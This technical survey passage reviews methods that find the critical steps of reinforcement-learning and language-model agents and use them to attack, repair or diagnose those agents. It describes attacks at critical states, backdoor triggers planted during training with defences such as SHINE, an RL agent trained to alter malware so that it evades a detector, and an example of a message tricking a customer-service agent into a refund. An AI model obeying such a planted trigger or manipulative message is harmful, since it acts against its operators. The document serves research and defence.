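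Explanations are more informative when they identify a particular agent's mistakes. Cheng and colleagues report that in one Connect 4 game lost by a weaker agent, StateMask highlighted the agent's second-to-last move. The agent dropped its piece in the seventh column, which made losing unavoidable, but the second column would have left it a chance. An opponent who learned of this mistake could try to reach the same position again, without controlling the agent. The agent's developer could use the same information to correct the move, as Guo and colleagues used EDGE to decide when to hide a disruptive opponent from the agent.

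None of these experiments measured what the explanation added, because the researchers who produced each ranking also carried out the attack. A direct test would give two attackers the same access to an agent and the same amount of compute, show the explanation to only one of them, and compare the damage they do. Repeating the test with less and less access would show when the explanation starts to matter.

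## Repairing an agent at its critical states

A developer who knows where an agent went wrong still has to find out what it should have done there. *Patching* means changing an agent's behaviour at or from its critical states to raise its return. EDGE stores better moves in a table, StateMask retrains the agent from its critical states, and RICE trains it from a mixture of critical states and ordinary starting states. For strong agents in games with a winner, the gains have mostly been a few percentage points, far less than the same agents lose under attack.

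### A table of better moves

Guo and colleagues patched agents without retraining them:

1. They collected games that the agent had lost and ranked the steps of each.
2. They replayed each game up to its five most critical consecutive steps, took random actions for those five steps and let the agent finish.
3. They tried this ten times per lost game. Whenever the agent won, they stored the five states and the random actions in a look-up table.
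4. In new games, the agent took the stored action if it found its current state in the table, and otherwise followed its own policy.

The table shows the change in win rate over 500 new games, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Game | EDGE | RUDDER | Saliency | Attention | Rationale network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +2.75 | +1.89 | −1.13 | −0.58 | −3.66 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +2.91 | +1.76 | +0.92 | +0.44 | +1.68 |
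| Kick-And-Defend | +1.21 | +0.96 | +1.17 | +0.57 | +1.21 |

EDGE's lead was significant over all four other methods in You-Shall-Not-Pass, but only over attention in Kick-And-Defend. In Pong it was significant over saliency and the rationale network.

Patching can lower the win rate because a state from a lost game may also occur in games the agent would have won. The stored action that turned the loss into a win may lose some of those games. A larger table corrects more losses but also causes more new ones. When Guo and colleagues allowed 20 tries per lost game instead of ten, EDGE's gain in Pong rose to 4.84 points. With 30 tries it fell to 0.80, below RUDDER's 3.28.

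They also had the Pong agent follow the table only 14% of the time, the share of games in which it met a stored state and lost. This reduced the rationale network's loss from 3.66 points to 1.77, but also reduced EDGE's gain to 1.28. Training the policy network to imitate the stored moves barely worked, because the network often forgot what it had already learned.

One result suggests that chance affects these figures. Guo and colleagues write that the saliency method never found a winning replay in Pong, which left its table empty and its results at zero, but they list losses of 1.13 to 2.38 points for it. If the table was empty, the agent hadn't changed, and chance alone produced losses at least as large as some of EDGE's gains.

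Another problem in the robot games is that the agent must repeat a recorded game almost exactly before it can use the table. A state in You-Shall-Not-Pass consists of 380 numbers, and two states count as the same only if the differences between them add up to less than 0.0001. Guo and colleagues think the agent can repeat games this closely because games start in similar states and the agent follows the same policy.

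Cheng and colleagues got much smaller gains when they tested the look-up table in the StateMask paper. Across four rankings in the two robot games, the gains ranged from 0.00 to 0.75 points. With EDGE's ranking, the gain was zero in both games. A zero gain is unsurprising in Kick-And-Defend, where the players and the ball start in random places, but that leaves the original gain of 1.21 points there unexplained.

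### Training again from the critical steps

For StateMask, Cheng and colleagues replaced the table with further training. They replayed recorded games up to the start of the most critical run of steps, then let the agent play to the end and learn from the result. During training, the agent can try many actions in a state, and its network can apply what it learns to similar states as well as exact matches.

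They patched agents in seven games, leaving out CartPole, Breakthrough and StarCraft II because the agents in those games were already nearly optimal. The table gives the gains in win rate for the six games that have a winner.

| Game | StateMask | Best other ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 2.47 | 0.23 (state value) |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.42 | 1.07 (state value) |
| Connect 4 | 2.40 | 2.00 (EDGE) |
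| Pong | 1.87 | 1.47 (lazy gap) |
| Kick-And-Defend | 1.37 | 1.03 (EDGE) |
| DouDizhu | 0.47 | 0.20 (lazy gap) |

StateMask's ranking gave the largest gain every time, including in Pendulum. But Cheng and colleagues didn't compare this method with restarting from random states, or with the same amount of further training from the usual starting states, so some of the gains may come from the extra training alone.

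The gains were much larger for four deliberately weak agents.

| Game | StateMask | Range of the other rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 69.00 | 65.80 to 68.80 |
| Connect 4 | 37.60 | 24.80 to 36.20 |
| Pong | 13.60 | 5.40 to 12.00 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10.26 | 4.78 to 8.43 |

Three of these agents were only half trained, so they would probably have improved with more training of any kind. In Breakthrough, switching from the worst ranking to the best added only 3.2 points to a gain of about 66. The ranking made more difference in Pong, where the gain with StateMask was more than twice the smallest gain.

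### Mixing the starting states

A year later, in RICE, Cheng and colleagues identified two weaknesses in this approach. An agent that always starts from critical states may become good at those states and worse at the task as a whole. Further training may also fail to get the agent out of a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves. RICE mixes in ordinary starting states to deal with the first weakness and rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states to deal with the second:

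1. With probability p, run the agent for an episode, use the state mask to find the most critical state, and reset the simulator to that state. Otherwise, begin in an ordinary starting state.
2. Let the agent play on from there and record the states, actions and rewards.
3. Add a novelty bonus to each reward.
4. Update the policy with PPO, and update the network that calculates the bonus.
5. Return to step 1.

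The bonus comes from a technique called *random network distillation*:

new reward = ordinary reward + λ‖f(s′) − g(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached, f is a network with fixed random weights, and g is a network that learns to predict f's output. The prediction is accurate for familiar states and poor for new ones, so the bonus is larger for new states. The bonus shrinks as the agent sees more of the environment.

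Cheng and colleagues found that p worked best at 0.25 or 0.5. Results were poor when the agent started only from ordinary states (p = 0) or only from critical ones (p = 1). Every positive value of λ they tried worked better than no bonus, and the exact value mattered little.

They added the parts of the method one at a time for an agent that alters malware to evade a detector. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in 500 test runs from ordinary starting states.

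| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 33.8% |
| Further training from ordinary states | 38.8% |
| Further training from critical states only | 36.2% |
| Both kinds of starting state | 58.4% |
| Both kinds, with the novelty bonus | 68.2% |

The agent trained only from critical states succeeded in 50.8% of runs when the tests also started from critical states, and in 36.2% when they didn't. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted. The gap may also exist because critical states are easier places to start, and they don't report the original agent's success rate from those states. However, mixing in ordinary states raised the success rate by 22 points, which fits their explanation.

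The agent's choice of actions also changed. The original agent chose the same one of its 16 possible actions 4,914 times out of 4,919. After training only from critical states, the agent relied almost as heavily on a different action. The fully patched agent varied its actions more, but still chose one action 89% of the time.

### The bound behind RICE

Cheng and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the patched agent can fall short of the best possible policy. Let ρ be the distribution of ordinary starting states and d_crit the distribution of critical ones. Training then starts from the mixture

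μ(s) = β d_crit(s) + (1 − β) ρ(s)

where β is the share of critical starts. The argument has four steps:

1. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the best policy's actions, measured in the states that the best policy visits.
2. Suppose training has nearly converged. In the states the patched agent visits when it starts from μ, the best available action then improves on its policy by less than ε on average.
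3. The best policy may visit some states more often than the patched agent does, so the limit in step 2 has to be multiplied by the largest ratio between the two frequencies.
4. An agent that starts from μ spends at least a share (1 − γ)μ(s) of its discounted time in state s, and μ(s) is at least β d_crit(s).

Together these give

V_best − V_patched ≤ ε / (β(1 − γ)²) × maxₛ [d_best(s) / d_crit(s)]

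where d_best(s) is the share of discounted time that the best policy spends in s. The last factor is the *mismatch coefficient*. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where only 0.1% of critical starts begin, the coefficient is at least 100.

The inequality holds for any choice of restart states, so it doesn't by itself favour critical states over random ones. To justify choosing critical states, Cheng and colleagues also claim that selecting states by importance is equivalent to sampling them from a better policy than the agent's, and that a better policy never has a higher mismatch coefficient than a worse one.

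The first claim isn't true in general. No policy can reach the tenth step of an episode more often than the ninth, but a set of critical states can contain many tenth steps and no ninth steps. The proof also relies on importance being proportional to action value, which situation C contradicts.

The second claim is an assumption, which they check only in a task with two states. It fails, for example, when a risky route gives a reward of 10 and a safe route gives 5. One policy takes the risky route but makes a mistake near the end nine times in ten and gets nothing, so its average reward is 1. Another policy always takes the safe route and gets 5. The second policy is better, but its mismatch coefficient is infinite because it never visits the states on the best route.

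The same can happen to RICE, because it picks only the most critical state in each episode. If the best policy needs a state that never ranks first, d_crit is zero there and the bound becomes infinite. Random restarts would include that state as long as the agent visits it. Even with a small mismatch, the bound is loose, because the factor ε / (β(1 − γ)²) is 40,000ε when γ = 0.99 and β = 0.25. The theory gives a reason to train from a wide range of states, but only experiments can show whether critical states are better than random ones.

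RICE also assumes that the original agent already visits the states that the best policy visits. Cheng and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in Mountain Car, using an agent that often remained stuck near the start after a million training steps. The states it visited were of little use as new starting points, and RICE did no better than the novelty bonus alone.

### How much does the ranking add?

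Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on eight tasks. In one comparison, they kept the same mixture of starting states and the same bonus, but replaced the critical states with randomly chosen states that the agent had visited. Higher numbers are better, and the malware figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical states only | RICE with random states | RICE |
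|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559.44 | 3638.75 | 3652.06 | 3648.98 | 3663.91 |
| Walker2d | 3768.79 | 3965.63 | 3966.96 | 3969.64 | 3982.79 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2024.09 | 2133.31 | 2085.28 | 2132.01 | 2138.89 |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
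| Malware | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

RICE had the best result in every task. Training only from critical states made the driving and network-defence agents worse than before. RICE also beat Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, in which an existing policy plays the first part of an episode and a new policy plays the rest.

The ranking's share of the total gain is

(RICE − RICE with random states) / (RICE − before)

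By this measure, the ranking accounts for 6% to 14% of the gain in the four simulated-robot tasks, 58% in malware, 67% in selfish mining and 79% in driving. In network defence, patching improved the agent when it restarted from critical states but made it worse when it restarted from random ones.

In Hopper, the gap of about 15 points between critical and random states is smaller than either standard deviation (21 and 39). The malware result is also uncertain, with a gap of 8.93 and standard deviations of 8.71 and 7.60. The evidence that the ranking helps is strongest in driving, selfish mining and network defence, possibly because a running robot repeats much the same stride throughout an episode, so one state is about as useful a starting point as another, whereas a driver may face a decisive lane change only once. In one driving example, the mask highlighted the moment when the car crossed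 two lanes into another car's path, and the patched agent avoided the collision.

With random states, the scheme did worse than ordinary further training in five of the eight tasks, including driving, though sometimes only slightly. So the novelty bonus and the mixed starts can't explain RICE's success in those tasks without the ranking. In all four robot tasks, ranking states with RICE's own mask gave the best results, followed by AIRS, integrated gradients and then random states, but most of the differences were small.

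Changing the reward function produced the highest success rate in the malware task. The agent sometimes applied the same change to a file several times in a row. The mask scored only the first as important, although the agent received similar rewards for all. This led Cheng and colleagues to discover that the reward function compared each new version with the original file instead of the previous version. They corrected this and tripled the intermediate rewards, which were often close to zero. An agent trained with the new rewards succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% under the old ones and 57.53% after patching with RICE.

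### Why repairs gain less than attacks cost

With StateMask's ranking, an attack lowered the Pong agent's win rate by 84.90 points, but patching raised it by only 1.87. One reason is that a strong agent has little left to gain. Cheng and colleagues report that this agent's average reward was 0.906, with a win worth 1 and a loss 0, so it lost about 9.4% of its games. Patching recovered about a fifth of those losses.

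The runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass had more room to improve. The strongest attacks lowered its win rate by 61.93 points, presumably to zero, so it normally lost about 38% of its games. Patching still raised its win rate by only 2.42 points. Some of the losses may have been unavoidable against that blocker.

Good actions can also be much harder to find than bad ones. An attacker only needs to know when to interfere, but a developer also needs to know what the agent should do. Suppose an agent must make five correct moves in a row, and only one of its four options is correct each time. An attacker who makes the agent move at random will ruin the sequence 99.9% of the time. A developer who tries random moves will find the correct sequence once in 1,024 attempts on average, so ten attempts have about a 1% chance of finding it.

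A repair must also work in future games, because it changes the policy that the agent will use in every game, including those it was already winning. An attacker, by contrast, can ruin games one at a time.

Most measures of criticality show how much an agent could lose by acting differently. A developer needs to know how much it could gain:

room for improvement = maxₐ Q(s,a) − Q(s, agent's action)

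In situation B, an agent that takes the only good action has a lazy gap of 4.5 but no room for improvement. In RICE, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that restarting from a critical state teaches an agent little if it has already learned the best action there. They suggest filtering out such states by checking whether the policy has converged there, or by using the *temporal-difference error*, which is the difference between the agent's value estimate for a state and the estimate it gets from the next reward and the next state. They leave both ideas to future work.

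The filter could matter a lot for RICE, because its mask favours states where the agent already acts well and tends to miss mistakes that are worse than a random action. RICE may still correct such a mistake if the agent reaches it after restarting from an earlier state.

Cheng and colleagues describe earlier methods in which people, including non-experts, point out the action an agent should have taken. This avoids the need to search for a good action, but it takes time and becomes difficult when there are many possible actions.

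*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to choose the critical states, so no mask needs training. The model reads recorded episodes, picks the states where the agent's action strongly affects its future rewards, and explains each choice, which can help with the later repair. For Pong, the prompt states that an episode ends when the ball passes a certain coordinate and instructs the model to look for actions likely to cause this. Much of the knowledge about which states matter thus comes from the person who writes the prompt. The model doesn't try other actions, so its choices need to be tested against random restarts, as RICE's were.

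### Hiding a disruptive opponent

Guo and colleagues achieved a much larger gain when they defended an agent against a disruptive opponent. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, they used EDGE to compare the runner's wins and losses against the blocker that deliberately falls over. The steps in which the blocker fell had the highest weights in the games the runner lost, and mattered less in the games it won. They suspected that the sight of the falling blocker was distracting the runner, so they hid the blocker from it at the critical steps of lost games.

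The table shows how much this raised the runner's win rate, depending on which method chose the steps.

| Method | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| EDGE | 35.30 |
| Rationale network | 25.42 |
| Attention | 25.10 |
| Saliency | 12.69 |
| RUDDER | 8.54 |

EDGE's lead over every other method was significant. This repair avoids both difficulties described above. The runner was losing games it could have won, and Guo and colleagues already had an idea of what would help, so they didn't need to search for better actions.

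The comparison between methods suggests that timing matters, but it doesn't include hiding the blocker at random times or throughout the game. Guo and colleagues report results only against the disruptive blocker. Against an ordinary one, a runner that can't see its opponent at important moments may do worse. A disruptive opponent might also adapt by falling when the runner can still see it.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

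An attacker who interferes with an agent's training can plant a *backdoor*, which makes the agent misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. The trigger might be a small pattern on the screen or a sequence of moves by an opponent. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to find the trigger and then retrains the agent to ignore it.

As Cheng and colleagues describe in their survey, SHINE first collects episodes from the environment where the trigger appears. It looks for the states in which the trigger is probably active, then for the features of those states that the agent's decisions have in common. It therefore both ranks moments and explains what the agent responded to in them. SHINE then retrains the policy to remove the trigger's effect while preserving the policy's performance when no trigger is present. Yuan and colleagues argue theoretically that this improves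 the agent's performance in the environment with the trigger.

Finding the trigger gives the developer a specific fault to correct, but the method depends on finding it accurately. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) compared its own defence with seven others, including SHINE. In both single-agent and cooperative tasks, SHINE accurately reconstructed triggers that consisted of a pattern in the observation. It had trouble in competitive games, where the trigger was a complex sequence of events, possibly because no single state contains the whole sequence. Retraining the agent without looking for a trigger helped somewhat in the single-agent and cooperative tasks but failed in all the competitive ones.

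BehaviorGuard doesn't try to identify the trigger. In its own tests, it performed about as well as SHINE when triggers were present and didn't harm agents when triggers were absent. *PolicyGuard* (2026) aims to detect backdoors at individual steps while the agent is running. In its comparison, SHINE could collect complete episodes before making predictions, but an operator who has to stop an agent before it acts on a trigger can't wait that long.

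## Decisive steps in teams and in language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far act alone or against an opponent. To protect or repair a team, a developer has to know which member matters and when. In agents built on language models, a step may be a sentence of reasoning or a call to a tool such as a database, and replacing it with a random one makes little sense. Researchers have extended state masks to teams, but they mostly use other interventions for language models.

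### Which member of the team matters

In games with several agents, StateMask trains one mask at a time and holds the other agents fixed. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) presents EMAI, which trains all the masks together because one agent's importance may depend on what its teammates do. As in StateMask, the masks are trained to keep the expected return unchanged, and a mask's probability of keeping its agent's action shows how important that agent is at that moment. As in RICE, the masks also receive a bonus for every action they replace.

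In a team of 27 there are about 134 million combinations of "keep" and "replace" at each step, so EMAI gives each mask its own value estimate Qᵢ and combines them into a value for the team:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), where f never falls when one of the Qᵢ rises

Each mask can then choose for itself, because a choice that raises its own value can't lower the team's.

This shortcut can't represent teammates who back each other up. Suppose two defenders cover the same attacker and either one is enough. Replacing the first defender's action is harmless if the second plays normally, but harmful if the second also moves at random. With this form of f, whether replacing the first defender's action is better or worse than keeping it can't depend on the second defender's mask. EMAI may therefore mark one defender as important and the other as unimportant, although they are interchangeable.

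Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. At every step they randomised the action of the agent ranked highest, then compared the effect on reward with doing the same to an agent chosen at random. This measure is the relative reward difference used for AIRS, applied to agents instead of time steps. EMAI scored highest in all seven tasks, by 11% to 118%. In the largest battle, 27 units against 30, the other methods did about as well as a random choice or worse.

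The random choice is a useful control, but like the random states in the ARCS test, it doesn't account for clustering. The highest-ranked agent may stay the same for many steps, while the random choices are spread over the whole team. The test also intervenes at every step, so it checks which agent matters at a given moment but not which moments matter most.

To attack the team, Chen and colleagues added noise to the highest-ranked agent's observations. To repair it, they stored what critical agents had observed and done in high-scoring episodes, and had the highest-ranked agent take the stored action when it later met a similar observation. The table shows the change in the team's reward. The other methods are StateMask, a value-based ranking and a gradient-based ranking.

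| Task | Attack, EMAI | Attack, best other | Patch, EMAI | Patch, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, mixed units | −0.68 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.37 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | −1.41 | −0.48 | +1.11 | +0.90 |
| StarCraft, eight marines | −1.43 | −0.53 | +0.92 | +0.71 |
| Football, counter-attack | −4.45 | −3.45 | +1.44 | +0.07 |
| Football, three against one | −2.30 | −1.89 | +0.33 | +0.03 |
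| Navigation, spreading out | −23.57 | −18.14 | +12.57 | +10.56 |
| Navigation, with communication | −7.18 | −6.24 | +0.72 | +0.24 |

EMAI had the best result in every test, but neither experiment included a randomly chosen teammate for comparison. In the second football scenario and the second navigation task, the standard deviation of the patching result was larger than the gain. Chen and colleagues also showed replays to 36 people. 75% found EMAI's choices closer to their intuition than the other methods' choices, and 58% thought EMAI helped to reveal flaws in a strategy. Like the StateMask survey, this survey measured agreement with people's intuition rather than their understanding.

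### Sharing what the masks find

*MAGIC-MASK* trains the policies and their masks together, so it doesn't explain an agent that has already been trained. Each mask gives a state a value between 0 and 1. The agent follows its policy if the value is above a threshold τ, normally 0.5, and acts at random otherwise. Agents regularly share a list of states, and each then avoids testing states similar to those its peers have tested. In Pong, every agent plays in its own copy of the game, so the agents share information but don't form a team.

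The stated aim is again to keep the return unchanged. Because the keep-or-replace decision is hard to optimise directly, training uses a substitute:

mask loss = (average mask value − τ)²

The reward doesn't appear in this formula, so any information about which states matter must come from the other terms in the objective. A mask that gives 0.5 everywhere has a loss of zero, yet it would randomise every action. The paper also describes the sharing inconsistently. In the main text, agents share the states where they acted at random, but in the appendix they share states with mask values above the threshold, where they follow their policies.

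Random actions at the states MAGIC-MASK chose lowered the reward by 15.0% to 16.2% in Connect 4, Pong, DouDizhu and a driving task, compared with 13.1% to 14.9% for the best other method in each task. In the football scenario with three attackers, the reward fell by 3.25, compared with 2.00 for EMAI. Sharing also seems to speed up training, since agents reached a target reward in Pong after about 1.3 million steps instead of 1.5 million.

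These figures need an independent check. The text treats a larger drop as better, but then describes MAGIC-MASK's drop as the smallest. StateMask's fidelity is exactly 0.78 in all four tasks, which is unlikely in games this different. The reported average reward in Pong is 22.5, although a standard game of Atari Pong ends at 21 points.

### Why random replacements don't suit language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Replacing a sentence with random tokens produces gibberish. If the gibberish disrupts the model, every sentence looks critical, and if it has no effect, none does. Neither result reveals much about the model's actual choices.

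Planting realistic faults is closer to the original idea. *VERSE* (2026) studies the software that connects a language model to its tools. It planted single faults of fifteen kinds in 297 successful runs and replayed them. Of 3,868 faults, 35.7% made the run fail. The rate was 44% to 50% for faults in tool calls, logic and edits, but only 6.7% for faults in the context given to the model. Rates for individual kinds of fault ranged from 0.4% to 99.2%. As with action gaps and lazy gaps, how critical a step looks depends heavily on what replaces it.

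Two faults together caused failure in 81.0% of runs, compared with about 59% expected if each fault independently caused failure at the average rate. The agents may often recover from one fault but not from two, although the pairs may also have included more of the harmful kinds of fault.

### Resampling a sentence

Another approach is to let the model write a different sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this to find the decisive sentences in a *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes before its answer:

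1. Cut the trace just before a sentence S and let the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Let it continue another 100 times from just after S.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose next sentence differs in meaning from S, as judged by a separate network.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The importance of S is the KL difference between the two sets of answers:

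KL[answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S]

If a correct answer counts as a return of 1, the continuations after S estimate Q(s,a) and all the continuations from before S estimate V(s), so their difference estimates the advantage of writing S. The method therefore compares S with sentences sampled from the model's own policy, rather than with sentences chosen uniformly at random. This keeps the alternatives realistic, but the method can only find mistakes that the model is fairly likely to make. If the model writes a fatal sentence once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 samples. If an agent always wrote the same sentence, there would be no alternatives to compare it with.

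A high score doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt the model's accuracy. Suppose the model has only one wrong answer to choose from. A sentence that raises its accuracy from 50% to 90% scores 0.51, and one that lowers it from 90% to 50% scores 0.37. When there are several wrong answers, a sentence that makes the model swap one for another can also score highly, even though a measure based on the return would give it zero.

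Bogdan and colleagues studied one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems that their model solved 25% to 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than sentences that calculated something. An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. This makes calculations look most important, but an earlier plan may already have made them inevitable.

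In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first of those binary digits is a zero. The model's chance of success fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. The forced-answer test missed this sentence because the model hadn't yet done the calculation that gives the answer.

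A second model showed the same pattern across sentence types, but twenty traces per model is a small sample. The choice of problems also matters, since a single sentence can change little on a problem the model always solves. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores are unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations differ in meaning from the original. They also say the method doesn't fully handle cases where several routes lead to the same answer. Each route can make the others look unimportant, as with the goalkeeper's two chances to stop a shot.

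### Naming the decisive error

A developer whose agent has failed usually wants to know which step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies failures in teams of language models in which one agent acts at a time, so the developer also wants to know which agent was at fault. A mistake by agent i at step t is a *decisive error* if correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is taken as the decisive error.

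The definition assumes that every step after the correction is also right. Suppose an agent misspells a search term at step 2 but finds the right page anyway, then adds up the figures wrongly at step 8. Under this assumption, correcting step 2 also corrects the addition, so the harmless misspelling counts as the decisive step. The action values used elsewhere in this field avoid this problem because they are calculated with the agent following its own policy afterwards, mistakes included.

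Nobody carried out these corrections for the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failures from 127 teams. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the records and judging where each team went wrong. Their instructions were to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, not the earliest one, and to "allow for some subjectivity". They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

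Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. It either read the whole record at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly split the record and chose the half that seemed to contain the error. The table averages accuracy over both parts of the dataset, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
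| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for identifying the step beat guessing by less than three points. Accuracy fell as the records grew longer and was close to zero for the longest, which had 93 to 130 steps.

Later methods are more accurate. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) applies the software fault localisation that Pouget and colleagues used on game-playing agents. Its method identifies the right agent in 57.61% of cases and the right step in 29.35%. The version that uses the Tarantula formula fails when a team never succeeds, because the formula compares failures with successes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy in its comparison on both parts of Who&When, but finds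 that step accuracy is still much lower than agent accuracy for every method.

The labels are part of the difficulty. *CatchBench* (2026) describes another dataset in which people marked 841 errors in 148 runs, or nearly six per run, so picking one as decisive is often a matter of judgement. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, avoids this by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. *ReCast* (2026) reports that this produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of them have more than one acceptable answer.

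Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that make its labels predictable. On another dataset, which mixes planted and natural errors, a classifier that saw only one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones, so their ranking depended on the proportion of each. High accuracy on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can find natural ones.

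### Correcting a step and letting the agent continue

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) argues that reading a record of an agent's run can't establish which step caused the outcome. In its example, a message tricks a customer-service agent into giving a refund. The agent makes the decision one step before it issues the refund, but the step that issues it looks like the cause. The paper proposes changing a step and running the agent again to see whether the outcome changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) also replaces steps and reruns the ones that follow, looking for the smallest change that turns failure into success.

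Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this into a test of how well one model can diagnose another's failure. The diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The simulator returns to that point, carries out the new action and lets the original agent finish. The score is

repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

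Each rate comes from five continuations. The second term is a placebo control, which removes the successes the agent would have had anyway on another try. The fidelity test for game-playing agents lacks this control. In the earlier notation, the score estimates Q(s, new action) − Q(s, agent's action). If the new action is the best one available, this difference is the agent's room for improvement.

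The tasks simulate the back office of an online shop, with refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from on their own. The best of 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. This is strong evidence that one well-chosen action can often rescue a failed run, at least in a simulator where the same failure recurs reliably.

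Canale and Soulis cite an analysis in which always blaming the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time on existing datasets. But when they made a strong model intervene only at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. A rule that predicts labels well may therefore be a poor guide to repair, much as the last frames of a lost Pong game predict the result but come too late to change it.

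Canale and Soulis also had models review recorded runs step by step and decide whether to replace an action that couldn't be undone, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of the five supervisors in this test, scoring 14.5 points lower than it had with hindsight on the same runs. Finding the critical step after a failure and recognising it as it happens appear to be partly different skills.

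### What each intervention replaces and costs

| Method | What changes | Replacement | Outcome | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMask | One agent's actions | Random actions | Average return | 800 to 80 million training steps |
| EMAI | Several teammates' actions | Random actions | Team's average return | Training a mask for every agent |
| *MAGIC-MASK* | Each agent's actions | Random actions | Return | 10 million training steps per agent |
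| Zhang and colleagues | One mistake, in the experts' judgement | A correct action, with correct steps afterwards | Success or failure | 84 hours of expert work |
| Bogdan and colleagues | One sentence | Another sentence from the same model | Distribution of answers | 100 continuations per sentence |
| Canale and Soulis | One action | Another model's correction | Success rate minus placebo | Ten continuations per diagnosis |

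Only the first three methods deal with agents that learned their task by reinforcement learning. The teams in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, which had instructions and tools but no reinforcement learning for these tasks. Bogdan and colleagues used models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the output of R1, a larger model trained by reinforcement learning. Canale and Soulis used existing language models without further training. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a diagnosing model, AgenTracer, that researchers did train by reinforcement learning, using about 2,500 labelled failures.

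Training a state mask takes a lot of compute, but the trained mask can then score new states with little. Resampling needs no training, but it must be repeated for every new trace. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, testing every sentence in an average trace would take about 14,400 continuations. If these averaged half the length of the full trace, they would total roughly 30 million tokens. ReplayRCA uses much less compute because it tests only the step that the diagnosing model picks, but it doesn't rank the other steps.

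Methods that need less computation try to predict what an intervention would show. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) identifies the faulty step without generating text, and runs in 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) predicts which events a replay would mark as having a large effect. On kinds of record it hadn't seen, its top five predictions included 93% of those events. However, it leaves replays with random variation to future work, and a language-model agent may act differently each time it runs.
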